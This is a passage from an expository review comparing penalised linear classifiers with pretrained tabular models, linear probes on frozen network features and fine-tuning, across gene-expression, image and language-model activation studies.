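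| Elastic net | 0.936 | 0.894 | 0.916 | 0.910 |

TabOmics beat TabPFN-3.5 on 32 of the 46 tasks, but the median difference was only 0.001. On 29 tasks, TabPFN-3.5's eight passes of at most 768 columns could not cover all the columns, so it might do better with more passes. TabPFN-3.5 was faster, taking a median of 3 seconds per test against 65 for TabOmics.

TabOmics beat the elastic net on 41 of the 46 tasks, and the average gap was 3.3 points of AUC. López-García and colleagues give a p-value below 0.001 for this comparison but no confidence interval for the gap. As they acknowledge, the p-value overstates the evidence because the tasks are not independent. Several tasks use different measurements of the same patients, so the 46 tasks come from at most 18 separate sets of samples.

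Two tasks account for more than a third of the gap. The elastic net scored exactly 0.500 when it used the number of copies of each gene to classify glioblastomas and ovarian cancers. A classifier scores 0.500 if all its weights are zero, because it then gives every patient the same output. Cross-validation had probably chosen too strong a penalty. Ridge could not have failed this way, because even an enormous ridge penalty leaves a classifier based on the plain average of the examples, which still ranks the patients. Without these two tasks, the elastic net averages 0.929, ahead of both tree methods, and TabOmics leads it by 2.0 points.

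On the eight tasks that use gene activity alone, a single pass of TabOmics had a mean AUC of 0.972, compared with 0.957 for ridge-penalised logistic regression on all genes and 0.953 for the elastic net.

These results add the linear baseline missing for TabPFN-Wide. On the five cancers in the earlier table, a single pass of TabPFN-Wide and the elastic net both averaged about 0.97. Pretraining on wide tables therefore brought the network from far behind a linear classifier to roughly level with it.

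López-García and colleagues did not analyse how the gap changes with n or d, but their scores for individual tasks allow a rough check. Each group of tumour patients has several kinds of measurement, so the number of columns changes while the number of patients stays nearly the same. A single pass of TabOmics led the elastic net by an average of 2.8 points with 244 to 1,046 columns of microRNA (a type of small regulatory molecule) and 1.9 points with 12,042 to 20,531 genes. Two of the eight microRNA tasks account for most of the larger gap, so there is no clear trend with d. The largest gaps depended more on the kind of measurement, especially copy numbers, than on d.

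The elastic net still won on a few wide tasks. It had the highest AUC of all methods (0.987) when classifying low-grade gliomas from copy numbers, where TabOmics scored 0.976. It was also slightly ahead on a glioblastoma task with 534 microRNA columns and on a toxicology data set with 171 samples and 5,748 genes.

A linear model can do poorly when labels depend on interactions between a few inputs, as they do in madelon, a data set the team had set aside for development. On madelon, the elastic net's AUC was 0.639, compared with 0.898 for TabOmics and 0.970 for TabPFN-3.5.

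### Elastic net on clinical outcomes

Most of the tumour tasks above involve predicting a subtype, and several subtypes are defined by gene activity, so the inputs almost contain the answer. A doctor would more often want to know whether a treatment will work, which is harder to predict from the genes.

Bohl, Theus and colleagues (2026), in *GeneICL*, tested models on 27 classification tasks of this more clinical kind, including treatment response, prognosis and transplant rejection. The median task had 144 samples and about 20,000 genes, so n/d was about 0.007. They also ran 25 regressions, most of them on how sensitive cancer cells are to drugs. They tuned the elastic net and the other conventional methods with 50 random settings in each training fold. Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies.

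| Method | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Correlation (regressions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneICL, ensemble | 0.742 | 0.592 | 0.528 |
| Elastic net | 0.735 | 0.621 | 0.500 |
| TabPFN-Wide | 0.731 | 0.556 | not applicable |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.726 | 0.575 | 0.488 |
| TabFM | 0.721 | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| TabICL, version 2 | 0.712 | 0.584 | 0.495 |
| CatBoost | 0.705 | 0.547 | 0.448 |
| Neural network trained from scratch | 0.684 | 0.566 | 0.414 |

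The elastic net beat every general-purpose table model on both measures of classification. Its AUC was five points higher than that of the network trained from scratch, as the old rule predicts.

Only GeneICL, which Bohl and colleagues designed for gene data, had a higher AUC than the elastic net. They trained a generator on 547,829 real RNA profiles, used it to produce artificial patients with realistic correlations between genes, and labelled these patients with random nonlinear functions. GeneICL works on principal components instead of genes. Converting genes to principal components loses nothing in the training data, because n patients vary in at most n − 1 directions, but the team then keeps only the components that explain 90% of the variance.

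GeneICL's AUC was 0.7 points higher than the elastic net's and varied by 0.2 to 0.4 points between three training runs with different random seeds. The elastic net's balanced accuracy was 2.9 points higher than GeneICL's. Pretraining on realistic artificial patients mattered more for regression than for classification. When GeneICL was pretrained on general-purpose artificial tables instead, its R² fell from 0.271 to 0.238, but its AUC barely changed. Bohl and colleagues leave open whether the small margin over linear models is due to the data or to the limits of current networks.

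The elastic net may have done better here than in the TabOmics tests because it was tuned more thoroughly. Another possible reason is that the signal is weaker here, with an AUC of only 0.74, and weak signals favour linear rules. The two sets of tests differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

### Does the gap shrink as n/d falls?

*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this question. It compares 23 models on 94 biomedical tables with up to 39,969 columns, with ridge, the lasso and the elastic net each tuned separately. Pretrained models had the best average ranks, at about 8 out of 21, while the three penalised linear models ranked about 11. Untuned logistic or linear regression ranked 15, so using it as the linear baseline would have made the pretrained models' lead look more than twice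 as large.

The top three models on the 18 classification tables with many columns and few rows were all pretrained. They were a version of TabPFN-2.5 with extra training on real tables, the standard TabPFN-2.5, and TabPFN-Wide. But across all 94 tables, the pretrained models' lead over the classical methods narrowed as the ratio of columns to rows rose (rank correlation −0.40). This fits a weaker form of the old rule, in which pretrained models still tend to win on wide data, but by less.

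Part of the narrowing could be an artefact, because Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues compared the best test score among seven classical models with the best among five pretrained ones. Chance inflates the best of seven scores more than the best of five, especially on the small test sets that wide tables usually have. The classical models also included support vector machines and nearest neighbours, so the comparison is not purely between pretrained and linear models.

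Outside wide biological data, the results differ between fields. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than logistic regression on all 14 loan-default data sets. Credit tables usually have many more rows than columns. On health records, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports no advantage for the pretrained models over older methods.

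## Linear classifiers on the features of a pretrained network

Another common way to use pretraining for images and text is to fit a regularised linear classifier to features from a pretrained network. An analyst passes each input through a large network trained on millions of images or documents, and records a few thousand numbers from one of its last layers as the input's features. The network's weights stay frozen, so the n labelled examples only have to determine the weights of the linear classifier.

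Buckmann and Hill (2024), in *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, tested this arrangement on 17 sentence-classification tasks with two to four classes. In one of them, the classifier has to tell whether a tweet is ironic. With 200 labelled tweets, the procedure is:

1. Add a short introduction and the question "Is this tweet ironic?" to each tweet.
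2. Run the text through Llama 2 7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, and keep the 4,096 numbers in its final layer.
3. Fit a ridge-penalised logistic regression to the resulting table of 200 rows and 4,096 columns.
4. Classify a new tweet by computing its 4,096 features in the same way and applying the fitted weights.

The ratio n/d is 0.05, so a linear rule could reproduce any labelling of the 200 tweets. The classifiers still did well on new sentences. Each figure below is an average over 50 random training sets.

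| Training examples | n/d | Accuracy, irony | Mean accuracy, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 70% | 69% |
| 30 | 0.007 | 78% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.024 | 82% | 80% |
| 250 | 0.061 | 85% | 82% |
| 400 | 0.098 | 86% | 83% |

Llama 2's own yes-or-no answers were 66% accurate on irony and 62% accurate on average. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, averaged 77% without any labelled examples. The linear classifier is more accurate than Llama 2's own answers because those answers depend only on the scores for a few words, such as "Yes" and "No". The classifier can move the threshold between those scores and use the other directions in the feature space.

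### Why a few hundred labels are enough

The 4,096 features are strongly correlated. Buckmann and Hill found that the ten directions of greatest variation accounted for 58% to 79% of the variance, with a median of 63%. Accuracy often peaked with 30 to 50 directions, so 200 labels provide four to seven examples per direction. The correlation came partly from adding the question to the text. Without the question, the median share of variance in the first ten directions fell to 39%, and accuracy on small training sets was 10 to 20 points lower in the two tasks they checked.

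Suppose the two clusters are as far apart as in the hospital example. According to the two-cluster formula, a classifier trained on 200 examples would then have an error of 21% if the features varied equally in all 4,096 directions, but 2.5% if they varied in only 40.

Pretraining also tends to straighten the boundary between the classes. If the boundary were strongly curved, low effective dimension would not help a linear classifier. A language model's last step is a linear map from its features to a score for each possible next word, so training favours features in which the distinctions that affect the next word are linear. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) likewise attributes the success of linear classifiers on these features to architectural constraints. Abrol and colleagues saw the same effect in brain scans, where linear classifiers nearly matched a deep network when given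 the output of one of its last layers.

The choice of penalty follows from these correlations. With seven examples per class, Buckmann and Hill's formula predicts that about 2.4 of 4,096 unrelated features would separate the classes perfectly by chance. A lasso can easily select one of those, and it generally did worse than ridge on small training sets. On larger ones, it often came close to ridge while using fewer than five features.

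The strength of the ridge penalty mattered little, and the weakest penalty tested gave the best accuracy. This may be because the strongest direction held a median of 23% of the variance. If that direction has little to do with the label, a weak penalty lets the classifier correct for it, as in the hospital example, where the amount of tissue shifted many genes together.

A higher n/d did not mean better accuracy. A smaller network designed to represent sentences produced only 1,024 features, which quadrupled n/d. But with 100 labels, linear classifiers trained on its features had a mean accuracy of 73%, compared with 80% for those trained on Llama 2's features.

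### Images: a frozen network or fine-tuning

The alternative to freezing the network is fine-tuning, which continues to train the pretrained weights on the labelled examples. Low-rank fine-tuning trains fewer parameters by keeping each pretrained weight matrix fixed and adding a trained correction that is the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and a correction of rank 16, it trains 32,768 parameters instead of 1,048,576.

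Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, compared both approaches on 11 image collections with 1 to 16 labelled images per class. Their main networks learned from images and captions together, so they can turn a class name such as "a photo of a lily" into a point in the same space as the images. The name then serves as a prior. If a class has n images with average x̄ and a name at t, the best estimate of the class centre is

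(n x̄ + κt) / (n + κ),

where κ is the variance of the images around their centre divided by the variance of the name around it. A name is therefore worth κ images. Bensaid and colleagues measured κ as 4 for CLIP, an older network, so the name has 80% of the weight with one image per class and 20% with 16. Their classifier is a logistic regression that counts the name as additional training examples and whose ridge penalty pulls the weights towards the name instead of towards zero.

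| Images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear, no class names | 45.8% | 58.0% | 68.0% | 74.5% | 78.8% |
| CLIP, linear, with class names | 71.1% | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.8% | 81.4% |
| CLIP, low-rank fine-tuning | 72.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% | 80.3% | 83.0% |
| DINOv3, linear, no class names | 62.0% | 71.3% | 78.9% | 83.1% | 86.2% |
| PE-Core-L, linear, with class names | 87.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% | 90.3% | 91.4% |

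On CLIP, fine-tuning beat the linear classifier at every size, but by less than two points once the linear classifier also had the class names. The first and third rows come from earlier publications, so small gaps could also reflect differences in tuning.

Better features mattered more than fine-tuning. DINOv3 is about the same size as this version of CLIP but learned from images without captions. A linear classifier on its 768 features overtook fine-tuned CLIP between two and four images per class. Fine-tuned CLIP did better with fewer images because it had the class names as a prior, which DINOv3 did not. On features from PE-Core-L, a newer and larger model than CLIP, Bensaid and colleagues' logistic regression did at least as well as every earlier method they re-ran. Replacing the logistic loss with the squared loss lowered performance by 1.3 to 1.8 points.

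Whether a linear layer is enough also depends on how the network was pretrained. *MIM-Refiner* (2024) reports that logistic regression on frozen features from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, classified 60.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly with one training image for each of the 1,000 classes, and 74.4% with five. For networks pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, it used fine-tuning even with this few training images because such networks benefit from it. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) found that a linear layer was consistently worse than fine-tuning for small networks. It explains that a linear layer uses only the final features, while fine-tuning can also build on what the lower layers have learned.

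Medical images have produced larger gaps. Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, trained classifiers to tell dividing tumour cells from lookalikes, using 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of two collections. In the larger collection, these shares are roughly 50, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 training cells. The networks, most of them pretrained on tissue images, supplied up to about 2,500 features per cell. When the results of seven networks were pooled, low-rank fine-tuning had a significantly higher AUC than the linear layer at all four sizes. With all the data from the larger collection, one of the best networks had an AUC of 0.88 with fine-tuning and 0.84 with the linear layer.

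The comparison has two weaknesses. Ammeling and colleagues trained the fine-tuned networks on altered copies of the images but gave the linear layers only the originals. They also report the same linear scores, to two decimal places, on both collections for all nine networks and all three accuracy measures. One set is probably a copying error, so the gap at full size is reliable for at most one collection.

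The effect of fine-tuning on whole tissue slides varies with the network. *ALICE* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised its network's score from 0.45 to 0.73 on sorting breast tumours into three types, and from 0.74 to 0.92 on detecting cancer in lymph nodes. In *Can We Simplify Slide-level Fine-tuning of Pathology Foundation Models?* (2025), full fine-tuning improved one network's balanced accuracy on breast tumours from 0.54 to 0.58 but lowered another's from 0.38 to 0.33. On a seven-class version of the task, the second network's score fell from 0.23 to 0.14. Its final scores of one-third and one-seventh are what a classifier gets by giving every slide the same label, so its training had evidently failed.

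The number of training examples at which fine-tuning overtakes a linear layer therefore depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Low-rank fine-tuning was ahead with one image per class on CLIP and with about 50 cells in the tumour experiment. Full fine-tuning seems to need far more examples. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) found that it was unstable with 5,123 training images on a task of detecting doctored photographs. For one network, the F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was 0.22 with full fine-tuning and 0.35 with low-rank fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), the training sets had from 20,000 to over a million images, and full fine-tuning beat ridge-penalised logistic regression on five of six data sets, with an average accuracy of 85.1% against 82.9%. No single experiment here compares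 full fine-tuning with a linear layer across the range from 5,000 to 20,000 images, so these results give only a rough guide to where the crossover lies.

### Language models: linear, nonlinear and attention-based classifiers

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much larger comparison on text. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page, and recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, at the last word of each text. These activations gave each text 3,584 features, and the training sets had 2 to 1,024 examples, so n/d was at most 0.29.

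The comparison covered ridge-penalised logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and small neural networks with one to three hidden layers. Each method had ten settings. With up to 1,024 examples, ridge-penalised logistic regression had the highest test AUC on more tasks than any other method.

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a sparse autoencoder would help when labels are scarce. This is a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, up to a million, most of which are zero. Ideally each number stands for one concept, so a few should be enough to classify a text. The researchers kept the 16 or 128 numbers that differed most between the classes and fitted a lasso-penalised logistic regression to them. They then used validation scores to choose between this classifier and the other five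 methods. Including the autoencoder classifier brought no average improvement at any training size. With very few examples, several methods had perfect validation scores, so the scores gave no basis for choosing between them.

The last word of a text may not be the best place to look, so they also tried an attention-based classifier. It computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ).

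Here xₜ is the list of activations at word t, and q and v are weight vectors learned in training. The classifier is linear in the activations apart from the weights aₜ, which determine how much each word counts. Its AUC was higher than that of logistic regression on the last word on 18 of the 46 tasks with published scores, lower on 21 and the same on seven. On average its AUC was only 0.6 points higher, but it gained 6 to 9 points on four tasks: recognising hate speech, happy tweets, sad tweets and places in Manhattan. The relevant words in such texts can appear anywhere, like the blips in the heart recordings.

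The gap can be very large when position matters more. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), an attention-based classifier predicted a language model's final answer from its activations with 88% accuracy, compared with 32% for a linear classifier. The attention-based classifier reached only 28% when trained on random labels, so it had not simply learned to solve the task itself. Both classifiers used the same training settings, which may not have been the best ones for the linear classifier, but that is unlikely to explain the 56-point gap.

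More flexible classifiers do not always do better. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) predicted which steps in a model's written reasoning were important. A small network with one hidden layer of 128 units, applied to the activations of all layers, was usually best. Classifiers with one or two transformer layers did worse and took much more compute to train.

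Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, constructed a task that a linear classifier should fail, deciding whether a subject and verb agree in number. They agree if both are singular or both are plural, so the label depends on a product, as in the XOR pattern. The inputs were 60 scores from linear classifiers, 30 for the subject and 30 for the verb. On activations from three small language models, the AUCs were:

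| Language model | Linear | Product of two weighted sums, plus linear part | All squares and pairwise products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.819 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 0.740 | 0.930 | 0.855 |
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 0.755 | 0.955 | 0.872 |

The middle method needs about 180 weights. The last one adds 1,830 squares and products to the linear part, and its AUC on the training examples was at least 0.995, so it was overfitting. So the best nonlinear classifier was the one whose prior matched the rule. Lee and Kondor also fitted classifiers directly to the full activations, and these did 20 to 32 points worse than the middle method. Few labels were enough to learn a nonlinear boundary here mainly because the earlier linear classifiers had already reduced the activations to 60 useful numbers.

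A nonlinear classifier cannot recover information that the pretrained network has discarded. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested CLIP's text features for colours and spatial relations. At the last layer, replacing a linear classifier with a small network raised the score for spatial relations only from 0.07 to 0.09. A linear classifier on word counts scored 0.36, and a small network on the same counts scored 0.22.

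These experiments did not fine-tune a language model on the same labels, so they can't show when fine-tuning would overtake a linear classifier on text. Buckmann and Hill mention the time, expertise and computing that fine-tuning requires as a reason to avoid it. They compared their classifier with prompting Llama 2 with two to five labelled examples per class. The prompting was consistently better on only two of the six tasks they tried.

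### Classifiers that learn the wrong thing

One of the 113 tasks was to distinguish human-written text from ChatGPT's. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.975, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that the classifier responded mainly to punctuation. In this dataset, ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The features were recorded at the end of the text, where this difference is easiest to detect.

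Suppose that 90% of the AI's texts and 20% of the human texts end in a full stop. If the two kinds are equally common, a classifier that checks only the last character is right 85% of the time. If someone removes the final punctuation, it gives every text the same label and its accuracy falls to 50%. As with batch effects in gene data, cross-validation would not reveal the problem, and a more flexible classifier could use the same shortcut. The remedy is to fix the data or test on texts without the flaw.

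The news-topic tasks had a similar problem. A single sparse autoencoder feature, which appeared to track text length, had an AUC of about 0.99 on all three. Such tasks are a weak test of which classifier is better at recognising topics.

A linear classifier can also expose faulty labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained one on sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or not. "An example of these substances be tobacco" was among the sentences labeled grammatical that it most confidently classified as ungrammatical. The majority classification of three large language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. The models can be wrong too, but that much disagreement makes small differences between classifiers on this task hard to interpret.

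### Do simpler classifiers transfer better?

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features* gives the best-known evidence that linear classifiers on pretrained features can beat fully fine-tuned networks when the test data come from a different source than the training data. On such data, the linear classifiers averaged 66.2% accuracy and the fine-tuned networks 59.3%, although fine-tuning was ahead by 2.2 points on data from the same source. The linear classifiers won on eight of the ten shifted data sets, and the other two were designed to resemble the training data closely.

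Fine-tuning can cause this because it usually starts with a random final layer, so the first updates change the pretrained features to suit a layer that is still wrong. Training then makes the new features and the final layer fit each other on the training images, but the final layer may classify unfamiliar kinds of images badly from their new features. A frozen network avoids this if its features are good for both kinds of image. *Transfer Learning Strategies for Pathological Foundation Models* (2025) found the same pattern in brain tumours, where fine-tuned networks lost more accuracy than linear layers on slides from other sources.

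Ammeling and colleagues found the opposite with low-rank fine-tuning. They trained on one of five tumour types and tested on the other four. Linear layers on the tissue-trained networks had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66, while three of the networks with low-rank fine-tuning scored 0.85 to 0.88, almost as high as on the original tumour type. Low-rank fine-tuning leaves most of the pretrained weights' structure in place, which may protect it from the damage that full fine-tuning causes. The altered training images may also have helped. If they varied in colour and sharpness, they would have prepared the fine-tuned networks, unlike the linear layers, for differences between scanners.

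Using fewer features did not make classifiers on frozen features more robust. Kantamneni and colleagues tested logistic regression and the sparse-autoencoder classifier on eight shifted versions of their tasks, such as translations into another language, and logistic regression did better overall. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a single autoencoder feature had an AUC of 0.999 on English texts but 0.64 on French ones, because it barely responded to the French phrase.

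The quality of the frozen features can matter more than either choice. Bensaid and colleagues trained their classifier on 16 images per ImageNet class and tested it on ordinary ImageNet and four altered collections, including sketches and artistic renditions. With CLIP's features, accuracy was 72.1% on ordinary ImageNet and averaged 58.5% on the altered collections. With PE-Core-L's features, the figures were 84.7% and 82.8%. Some of that robustness may come from pretraining images that resemble the test images, which Bensaid and colleagues note can inflate such results. Adding DINOv3's features to PE-Core-L's raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by 0.1 points and lowered it on all four altered collections.
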